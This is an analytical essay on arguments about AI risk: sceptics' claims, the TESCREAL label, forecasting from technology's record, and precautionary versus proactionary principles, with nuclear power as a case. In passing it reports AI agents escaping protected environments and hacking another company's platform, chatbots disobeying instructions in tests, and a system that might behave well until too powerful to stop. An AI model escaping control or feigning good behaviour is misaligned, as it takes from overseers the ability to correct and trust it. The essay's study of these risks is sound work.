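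Newton noted that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on infrastructure the next year. He also said that sceptics habitually focus on AI's weakest abilities while its builders extend the strongest ones. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had answered Andreessen's manifesto, used to publish questions that OpenAI's early models got wrong, but by 2023 GPT-4 could answer them all. Marcus told Newton that companies train new models on the examples he publishes, and that the models still fail on slight variations.

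Newton conceded that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake, but still made him the camp's main figure. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that a stupid AI can also be dangerous, because it can produce propaganda and, if someone uses it to aim weapons, its mistakes will kill people. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, through new ideas rather than larger language models, and wanted governments to prepare immediately. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns would justify this, because a global treaty takes about a decade and he wouldn't "bet the entire species" on his own forecast.

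So someone can doubt the current technology and still want action now. Capability scepticism conflicts most with concern about advanced AI when the sceptic thinks human-level AI will never come, or is so far off that preparing for it is a waste of time. There is almost no conflict for someone who shares Marcus's 5% estimate.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the political scientist David Karpf separates the dangers more usefully than Newton did. He says an emerging technology can go wrong by working as intended on a much larger scale, with results nobody expected, or by not working while institutions come to depend on it. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones meant to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 journalists assumed the system worked and asked whether such surveillance was acceptable. By 2024 an audit had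 found that it wasted New York officers' time. Karpf thinks the police bought a broken tool believing it would improve.

The worry about extinction is about the first kind of danger, but the hypothetical capability sceptic signed his pause letter because of the second. A product that failed in the laboratory would harm only its investors, but once a government buys it, its failures affect everyone.

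Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and calls himself an AI sceptic, replied with a taxonomy of sceptics. His *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* describes cognitive scientists who doubt that language models can reason, teachers who fear that students will stop thinking, artists, researchers on discrimination, and others. Willison (2024), whom Riley had placed among the technical sceptics, counted at least nine groups. Of these groups, Riley thought only the neo-Luddites came close to believing that AI "is fake and sucks". The teachers are the clearest counterexample, because they would have no reason to worry if AI couldn't do students' homework.

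Newton was therefore wrong about who the sceptics were. He had a better case on his main concern, how fast AI was improving, and his critics' position on that was weaker than they realised.

### One ideology or several

Some critics of AI companies think that alarm and hype about AI have the same source. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, one of which Torres used to belong to. The first is transhumanism. Its relatives extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism look forward to boundless expansion, runaway machine intelligence and the settlement of space. The rationalist community is devoted to better reasoning and the effective altruist community to doing the most good, while longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future.

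Torres made the charge in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres places Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and Andreessen, who thinks it will cure every disease, in the same techno-utopian worldview. In that worldview, advanced technology leads to immortality, abundance and trillions of people among the stars. In this account, the doomers share the utopian vision but recognise that pursuing it might backfire. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that the drive to build AGI has roots in the 20th-century eugenics movement, and that its backers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

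People who fear advanced AI and people who champion it do share some intellectual history, since the fear has transhumanist origins. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* accepts much of this history. A medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would notice how much they agreed on, such as voting and equal laws. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that our descendants can and should spread through space. Outsiders who don't know this will find their disagreement baffling.

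But Brennan argues that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI without wanting to upload anyone's mind. The label also hides the disagreement that matters most in practice. Whatever beliefs these two men share, one wants AI research to stop and the other thinks that delay kills people.

Torres has since answered the point about disagreement. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, they imagine a Silicon Valley party where guests argue about whether superintelligence should replace humans, merge with them or preserve their values. The guests all want to build superintelligence sooner or later and to see some kind of posthuman civilisation fill the universe. Torres now treats wanting to create a posthuman species as necessary for the label.

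This is a better definition than the one in 2023, when Torres was willing to count anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. It is also narrower, so the label no longer covers concern about advanced AI as such. The religious conservative in the first section doesn't meet the condition, and neither does anyone who simply doesn't want her children to die. But Torres also says that transhumanism is so common in Silicon Valley that many people there don't bother to mention it. This makes the condition hard to test, because a person's silence then counts as evidence that they hold the view.

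Even for people who do fit the description, shared intellectual origins can't settle whether the danger is real. Torres thinks longtermists care more about trillions of unborn people than about the eight billion alive now. Someone could reject that priority and still object to the deaths of the eight billion. Brennan says the argument with Torres is mostly about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

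Brennan also turns the accusation back on Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that for most of history half of all children died before they were 15, whereas 96% now survive. Brennan concludes that Torres rejects technological progress altogether, but allows that Torres may have put the point more strongly than they meant to. Judging by the quoted words, Torres is closer to opposing progress than most of the people they criticise for fearing AI.

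### The doubts after 2026

Some of the claims Salvaggio and Marcus made about what AI could do have since been tested. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By December, amid a wave of AI results, the blogger djbinder calculated in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025.

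Results in physics were similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right. The researchers initially marked several of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

After this, nobody can attribute AI's progress to smoother sentences and clever design, as Salvaggio largely did in 2025. Marcus wrote in 2024 that mathematical reasoning was among the weaknesses nobody had come close to solving. That is no longer true either. He usually explains such successes by saying that the model saw the answer in training, but that can't apply to a problem nobody had solved.

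Marcus was more accurate about how the progress would happen. He told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because of "other things beyond more data and compute". In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated recent gains, although computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for research. Kaplan's remark doesn't show that Marcus was right to want hybrids that combine language models with older kinds of AI.

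The prediction that most people would never pay for AI looks wrong, at least as a prediction about revenue. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July. This doesn't rule out a bubble. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman distinguishes critics who call language models a technological dead end from critics who say the economics don't work. The second group can accept all of AI's results in mathematics and still expect investors to lose money, just as investors in a useful railway can lose money if they pay too much to build it.

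Doubts about AI's reliability have held up better than doubts about its ability. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that when GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that did well at physics, couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. The flaw doesn't seem permanent, because in October the firm had measured a rate of 4% for one of Google's models. But a buyer who assumes that a model that excels at mathematics must also be reliable at clerical work could be repeating the mistake of ShotSpotter's customers with a much more capable product. Unreliability also matters unusually little in mathematics, since other people or a computer can check a proof before anyone relies on it. Nobody runs a comparable check on most decisions about welfare claims or job applications.

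This evidence removes one reason for dismissing the possibility that AI will escape human control, which was that AI systems weren't capable enough to worry about. It doesn't prove that they will escape. But people who still dismiss the possibility have to argue that very capable systems will keep following human instructions, or that ability in mathematics won't carry over to the skills needed to take control.

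The claims about power and distribution don't depend on AI being incapable. If a company owns a system that can do a physicist's work for a few dollars, Salvaggio's question about who controls the company becomes more pressing, and so does Gebru's. The trade unionist's complaint may already apply in call centres. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The fall coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it, and the industry's association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Finding out how much of the loss is due to AI will take better data on who lost their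 jobs and why.

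## Whether AI should be judged by the record of technology in general

People who argue about AI look for precedents because nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. One obvious precedent is technology as a whole. The argument from it is that new technologies have mostly done good and past alarms about them were mostly wrong, so alarm about AI is probably wrong too.

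This argument from the record is about how often fears of new technology come true, whereas the charge that concern about AI is another technopanic is about how such fears spread. It deserves to be taken seriously because someone who had predicted since 1800 that each new invention would turn out well would have been right far more often than wrong, including about vaccination, railways, anaesthetics and electric light. People who say that AI is different need to explain why, because opponents of earlier inventions said the same about those.

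In a weaker version of this argument, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses Hinton's admission that he was wrong about AI and radiologists' jobs as a reason to doubt alarm about AI. But one wrong forecast doesn't establish a record, and anyone can counter it with asbestos or leaded petrol, which people worried about too little.

### Counting the false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, most of them from a few books and articles. They accepted a case only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and scientists later had at least 67% confidence that the danger didn't exist. The four cases that passed were the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the 88, the danger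 was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, though critics had called it a false alarm. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled.

The count of four false alarms out of 88 leaves out any that governments didn't act on, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which did a lot of harm. Some of the unsettled dangers may also turn out not to exist. And because Hansen and Tickner started from alleged false alarms instead of all alarms, their count can't be used to estimate what share of warnings come true. But it does show that lists of supposedly foolish fears include many sensible ones, so such lists aren't enough to establish that past alarms were mostly wrong.

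### One bucket or many

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks "technology" is too mixed a category to forecast from. In *the technology bucket error*, she borrows Anna Salamon's term for the mistake of treating several different things as one. Salamon's example is a girl who bursts into tears after misspelling a word because she thinks it means she can't be a writer. Elmore thinks people make the same mistake when they predict what AI will do from what "technology" has done. Ploughs, butterfly hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses are all technology, so the fact that the next invention is also technology is very little evidence of whether it will be good.

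Her main counterexample is weapons. Governments have banned or restricted chemical and nuclear weapons, and she asks whether this has held the world back. She suspects that many enthusiasts treat weapons as a separate category, which leaves some of the worst inventions out of technology's record.

The example of weapons shows that not every technology is good. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that most are, because a few terrible weapons among thousands of useful inventions barely change the proportion. A defender of technology's record can also fairly say that weapons are designed to do harm and AI mostly isn't. But this does little to answer the concern about advanced AI, which is that a machine might do something its makers never intended. The restrictions on weapons are also a limited precedent for stopping AI, because they left most of chemistry and nuclear physics unrestricted.

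Elmore says AI could be classed as a "weapon" or, once it is as capable as people, an "alien mind" just as accurately as a "technology". Forecasters reason from a group of similar past cases, which they call a reference class. Most cases in a class as broad as "technology" don't resemble AI. "Alien mind" may be a closer match, but forecasters would have no past cases to reason from.

Which technologies we count can change the answer enormously. Under a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something hasn't happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). If we count 1,000 technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, the rule gives the next one about a 0.1% chance of doing so. But if we count only technologies that could conceivably have killed everyone, and there have been three, the rule gives 20%, about 200 times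 as high. Both counts are invented, and the rule is meant for cases where we know nothing else, so neither figure is an estimate of the danger from AI.

### A rule that evidence can override

Matthew Barnett gave the best answer to Elmore in the discussion below her post. He agreed that nobody can assume AI will be good just because it is technology. But he thinks it is reasonable to presume that technological progress is good until there is enough evidence against it. He likewise presumes that lying is bad, without believing that it always is. He also suspects that most people are too pessimistic about new technology, even though they happily use what was new a decade ago, and that this pessimism affects how they see AI.

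Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how such a presumption could work. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the record suggests that one technology in 100 is catastrophic, which means odds of 1 to 99. Then suppose we have specific evidence about AI that we would be 20 times likelier to see if AI were catastrophic than if it weren't. We multiply the odds by 20, which gives 20 to 99. The probability of catastrophe is then

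20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17%.

The record of technology greatly lowers the estimate in this calculation, from about 95% for someone who started at even odds and saw the same evidence to 17%. But it doesn't settle the question, because a catastrophe with a 17% chance is unlikely but still a far greater risk than people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

Other starting points and other strengths of evidence give very different results:

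| Share of technologies that are catastrophic, judging by the record | Evidence 5 times likelier if AI is catastrophic | 20 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 69% | 92% |

It is hard to say how strong the evidence about AI is. Early versions of safe technologies also go wrong, so when a chatbot disobeys its instructions in a test, the right multiplier for the odds of danger might be 2 instead of 20. Multipliers from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the evidence is independent, so ten worried experts who all got the idea from the same book shouldn't count as ten separate warnings. Reassuring evidence works the same way, with a multiplier below one.

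Elmore told Barnett she was confused about why he didn't already see AI as an exception. He replied that he hadn't seen a good argument for expecting catastrophe under normal business incentives. So they disagree mostly about how strong the evidence is, and much less about whether evidence could justify treating AI as an exception.

### Expecting good and still waiting

Another commenter, Julian Hazell, pointed out that someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, expect an amazing future in the other 90%, and still think 10% far too high, because the stakes are enormous and changing course would be much harder than with most technologies. Barnett agreed that the risk was too high and said he supported safety research and careful regulation. But he wouldn't call AI an exception to the rule, because he thought that in the most probable scenario it might be the best technology ever.

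A second illustrative sum shows why optimism and delay are compatible. Let *B* be the benefit if AI goes well and *L* the loss if it goes catastrophically wrong. With a 10% risk, going ahead now is worth 0.9*B* − 0.1*L*. Suppose a delay would halve the risk, at a cost of *c*. Waiting is then worth 0.95*B* − 0.05*L* − *c*, which is better than going ahead now when

0.05(*B* + *L*) > *c*.

Suppose advanced AI has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500. The expected value of going ahead now is then 90 − 50 = 40. Anyone who accepts these numbers is an optimist about AI even by Königs's test, since she prefers its arrival to the status quo. But if delay would cut the risk to 5%, the expected value would rise to 95 − 25 = 70, so she should also accept any such delay that loses less than 30 in other ways.

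Much depends on what goes into *c*. The biggest item may be the people who die while everyone waits, whom advanced AI might have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, it keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

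(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so we can't use it to decide whether to wait two years. When Bostrom allows safety research to reduce the risk over time, it is often best not to wait if the risk is low, and the best delay is usually less than ten years if it is higher. The longest delays make sense when research makes slow but useful progress. If the risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, never launching is best in his model. Although his is one of the best arguments for haste, for many of the assumptions he tries he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns, however, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

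Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now, which favours haste. His simplest model also treats a small chance of an enormously long life as more than making up for a large chance of dying today, which many patients would dispute. His later models allow for extra years being worth less. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

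The sum also assumes that waiting would halve the risk, which may be false if rivals don't wait. If one careful company paused while a reckless competitor carried on, the risk might fall only from 10% to 9%, and the optimist in the example should then give up at most 6 for the delay instead of 30. The risk could even rise if the careful company would otherwise have built advanced AI first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then encourage them to launch sooner, and so wouldn't always reduce the danger.

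### Disasters that leave no record

No technology has wiped out humanity, but this record has a selection problem, because nobody would be here to examine it if one had.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that Earth's survival can't show that cosmic disasters are rare. Even if such disasters typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had been lucky. Using other evidence, including how late the Earth formed, they conclude that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet at most about once in a billion years. But they say this limit doesn't generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology. Milan Ćirković, with Sandberg and Bostrom, argued more generally in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes occur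 if those catastrophes would leave no observers.

Philosophers still disagree about this. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that long survival is good evidence of safety. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth where a supervolcano could have ended all life, and Jill, a Martian who would have existed either way. Jill sees that life on Earth has lasted a very long time and sensibly concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has the same geological evidence, so he should reach the same conclusion, even though he couldn't have observed his own extinction.

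Rose (2024) shared the paper in a forum post of the same name, where a commenter called Trammell gave a small example. If the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, one safe year lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. Commenters found ways to defend part of the older argument, but these depend on unusual assumptions about which observers to count.

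Thomas's argument seems right to me, and if it is, the absence of extinction from the record is evidence about the risk. The strength of that evidence depends on how long people have been exposed to the danger. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the long history of our species to put an upper limit on the risk from nature. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about one in a million. They exclude dangers that humans have created, for which the record is much shorter. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If those weapons had a 1% chance of ending civilisation each year, civilisation would still have had about a 45% chance of lasting this long. We have no experience with machines that outdo us at everything, so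 we could learn little about them from the record even if there were no selection problem.

People do survive near misses and smaller disasters, so they can count them. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. If historians agreed that there had been four close calls in 80 years, each with a 1 in 20 chance of leading to nuclear war, that would suggest an average risk of 0.25% a year, even though no such war has happened. These numbers are made up, and the chance that a close call would have led to war is very hard to estimate. Governments also have reasons to hide close calls, so the count would probably be too low.

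A similar count for AI could include systems that got around their restrictions or caused harm before anyone stopped them. The count would be very useful if big failures usually follow smaller ones, as a bridge may crack before it collapses. It would be less useful if a capable system could behave well until it was too powerful to stop, because a clean record would then be weak evidence of safety.

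### How forecasters have fared

People predicting technology decades ahead have both overestimated and underestimated its growth. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction in the 1900s and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who thinks such growth usually levels off, fitted a curve to internet use and expected use to stabilise at around 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had said his prediction was only notional, and two examples can't show how often such predictions succeed, but they suggest caution about extending any curve from the history of technology to AI. Fisher and Severini think disputes about whether AI will transform society rest largely on such views of history, which technical expertise can't settle.

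The evidence about short-term forecasts is better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The public underestimated AI progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

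Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is more favourable to forecasters. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were fairly close too, though the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

These results concern what AI can do, and good forecasts of test scores don't show that anyone can predict a catastrophe. Even AI's effect on a single profession is hard to foresee, as Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows.

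## When a demand for precaution becomes opposition

Nobody can yet reliably forecast an AI catastrophe, so people have to decide what to do about the danger without knowing how large it is. Many of those who worry want developers to stop or slow down until they can show that the next system is safe. Critics often suspect that the delay would never end, and they point to nuclear power, where they think rules meant to make reactors safe ended up stopping people from building them.

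### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The weak form of the precautionary principle mostly rules out one reason for inaction. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where environmental damage might be serious or irreversible, they wouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. A government that follows this rule can still weigh costs, and can even do nothing, as long as its reason isn't simply that scientists are unsure.

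Hardly anyone objects to that rule, and AI easily meets its conditions if we extend it beyond the environment. Human extinction would be serious and irreversible, and nobody is certain whether AI will cause it. But most of the disagreement is about which measures are cost-effective, and the rule doesn't specify that, so someone could use it to defend either a yearly audit or a ten-year halt.

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires people to stop. The United Nations General Assembly adopted an early version in the World Charter for Nature of 1982: "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." Some later versions add that whoever wants to go ahead must prove that the activity is safe. AI also meets the Charter's condition, but so does almost every new technology.

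The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argues that the strong form can't guide anybody, because precautions are dangerous too. Suppose a regulator delays a new heart drug for three more years of tests. If the drug is harmful, the delay saves lives, but if it works, some patients will die without it. The regulator doesn't fully understand the effects of either choice, so the rule forbids both. Sunstein thinks people find the rule helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. They tend to fear losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they remember vivid disasters.

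Applied to AI, the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids releasing a more capable system, because the system might escape control. It also forbids halting development, because that might leave cancers uncured or let a less careful country take the lead.

A defender can limit the rule to irreversible harms. A cure delayed from 2035 to 2040 comes too late for many people but still helps later patients, whereas extinction is permanent. This settles most cases, but not those in which halting AI development might itself lead to extinction, for example because the world faced an engineered pandemic without the AI that could have designed a vaccine. Sunstein accepts something like this narrower rule. He thinks regulators can reasonably guard against the worst case when it would be catastrophic and its likelihood is unknown.

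### When to guard against the worst case

In a 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets out when it makes sense to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed this rule would never cross a road. Gardiner takes three conditions for using it from John Rawls and adds a fourth, that the outcomes must be realistic.

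1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that caution guarantees.
3. The other options could have results they can't accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic, not just imaginable.

AI probably meets the condition about probabilities. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces comments in which Soares describes experts as divided between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90%. With a spread that wide, no single figure deserves much trust. Someone confident that the chance is 90% can justify stopping with an ordinary expected-value calculation and doesn't need Gardiner's rule.

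People disagree more about whether the outcomes are realistic. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious. The reviewers argue that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, and that we can only ask how plausible they are. Their criticism of the claims about consciousness is fair, but a machine doesn't need to be conscious to escape control. They also searched for papers in September 2024, and the evidence has changed since then. In July 2026, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents got out of their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. This incident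 was far less serious than extinction, but it makes a loss of control harder to dismiss as fiction.

The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country might care little about what advanced AI would add to her life, but a man with an incurable cancer cares a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. A short delay comes closer to meeting this condition than a permanent ban, because people lose fewer of the gains.

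Extinction is clearly unacceptable. But maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favors caution only if the worst outcome of caution is more bearable than extinction. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first if democracies stopped. Anyone who thinks that would be as bad as extinction can't use maximin to decide whether to stop.

### The proactionary principle

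Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the Extropy Institute, proposed a rival rule in 2004. His "proactionary principle" starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict that freedom. They must count the losses a restriction would cause, including missed benefits, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm it is meant to prevent. They must also rely on science instead of public alarm. He also wants people to deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones.

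A restriction on AI could meet More's conditions. His rule of proportion would allow quite a heavy restriction to prevent even a 2% chance of extinction, if the restriction were likely to work. His preference for acting on known dangers counts against a restriction, though less strongly since AI agents began breaking out of test environments. The weakness of his approach is that it relies on people learning from their mistakes, which they can do only if they survive them.

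More and supporters of the strong precautionary principle disagree mainly about who must prove what. With advanced AI, the side that carries the burden of proof is almost certain to lose, because nobody can currently prove that it will be safe or that it will be disastrous. It would help to ask both sides what evidence they would accept. More's principle allows for this, since he wants decision-makers to set a time for reconsidering any restriction.

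### A condition that developers could meet

This suggests a test for telling precaution from opposition. A demand is precautionary if it sets a condition that developers could meet and allows the technology once they meet it.

One campaigner might want a new drug kept off the market until a trial of 10,000 patients shows that it doesn't damage the liver. Another might want it kept off the market without naming any condition for its release. Both may be sincerely worried about liver damage, but only the first has told the manufacturer what it must do to sell the drug. She has also committed herself to letting the drug be sold if the trial goes well, and everyone can see whether she keeps her word.

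The test applies to what people ask for, so nobody has to guess at their motives. Someone who dislikes technology can sign a conditional demand, but when developers meet the condition, she has to accept the technology or break her promise. The test also fits the definition of technoconservatism, since no safety condition would satisfy someone who objects to a change even where it would be safe.

A demand can pass the test and still be unwise. A ten-year trial for a new shampoo would be precautionary but silly. The losses from waiting still matter, as the expected-value calculation for delay shows, and they can far exceed the losses that the precaution prevents.

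### Conditions that work as bans

People can set a condition for AI development so high that it works as a ban. Some supporters of slowing AI down worry about this. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed a July 2026 letter about pacing AI, but promised to fight a future of "endless unachievable gates". A commenter on Roots of Progress argues that if we stop everything until someone guarantees that AI will do what we want, we will never proceed.

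The commenter is right about guarantees. No engineer can guarantee that a bridge will never fall, so a campaigner who demanded that guarantee would in effect be opposing all bridges. "Could meet" therefore has to mean that she can describe the evidence she would accept and that developers have some realistic way of getting it. It also matters who decides whether they have succeeded, because a condition is worth little if the people who want to ban the technology can prevent anyone from meeting it.

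But a condition can be hard to meet because the problem is hard. If engineers can't show that their bridge will hold a lorry, the inspector who keeps it closed hasn't made up an impossible condition. This makes demands about superintelligence difficult to judge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, developers could satisfy a strict condition in a reasonable time. If nobody can ever control a superintelligence, even a fair condition would rightly keep it out of reach for good.

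### What happened to nuclear power

Crawford, whose "solutionism" treats safety as part of progress, praises nuclear safety engineering, including the containment structures that he thinks helped prevent any casualties at Three Mile Island. But in the same discussion on Roots of Progress, he faults a review and approval system that gave regulators no incentive to balance costs against benefits.

In 1979 about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A thick containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had no comparable building. A rule requiring containment easily passes the test, because it specifies what the plant must withstand and lets a builder who complies go ahead.

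The approval system is harder to defend. A regulator who approves a nuclear plant that later melts down will face an inquiry, but one who rejects a plant that would have replaced a coal-fired one will never hear from the people whose lungs the coal smoke damaged. American law added to the problem. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can't consider costs when it decides what counts as adequate protection for the public, although it can when it requires anything beyond that. Congress didn't tell the commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy until 2024, when the commission was almost fifty years old.

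The evidence on construction costs only partly supports the critics. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, a 2020 study of American plants, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found that "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulations. Workers at recent plants were also up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. Regulation may have caused some of the extra supervision, but these figures show that builders had other serious problems too.

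In 2016, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared reactor costs across countries and found much milder increases in many of them than in the United States. In South Korea, where builders repeated a few standard designs, costs fell. Korean reactors have containment buildings too, so a country can evidently insist on strong engineering without making reactors unaffordable. American utilities had also begun cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island. They started in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast.

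Doing without nuclear power can kill people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed about half of its reactors almost at once and decided to phase out the rest. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and polluted the air. This supports Sunstein's point that a precaution can be dangerous, but it isn't evidence about approval rules, because politicians ordered the closures.

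The closest precedent for a conditional pause on AI is a 1976 California law. It bars new nuclear plants until a state commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The condition seems achievable, and Finland has since dug a repository deep in its bedrock, but the American government never opened one. It chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Nevada fought the plan for decades. The Obama administration dropped the plan, and California's condition remained unmet nearly fifty years after the law passed.

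The Californian condition was reasonable as written, but only the federal government could meet it, not a company that wanted to build a reactor. Opponents of nuclear power could also keep the ban in place by opposing every site for the waste. Wisconsin repealed a similar law in 2016, so legislators can correct a condition that has turned into a ban, though it took them more than thirty years.

A regulator for AI could avoid some of these mistakes. Under a policy framework from Anthropic, a government agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and its powers would come with safeguards against too much discretion. A duty to count a new model's benefits as well as its dangers would address Crawford's main complaint. But nuclear regulators had a great advantage because engineers already knew how to build a containment structure, and nobody has yet built the equivalent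 for a superintelligence.

### Bans that rest on risk alone

The test doesn't work well for people who want a permanent ban purely because of the danger. The Biological Weapons Convention has no expiry date and no provision for permitting germ weapons if they become safe, yet supporting it doesn't make someone an opponent of biology. Someone might similarly support a permanent ban on superintelligence because they believe no amount of research could make it safe enough.

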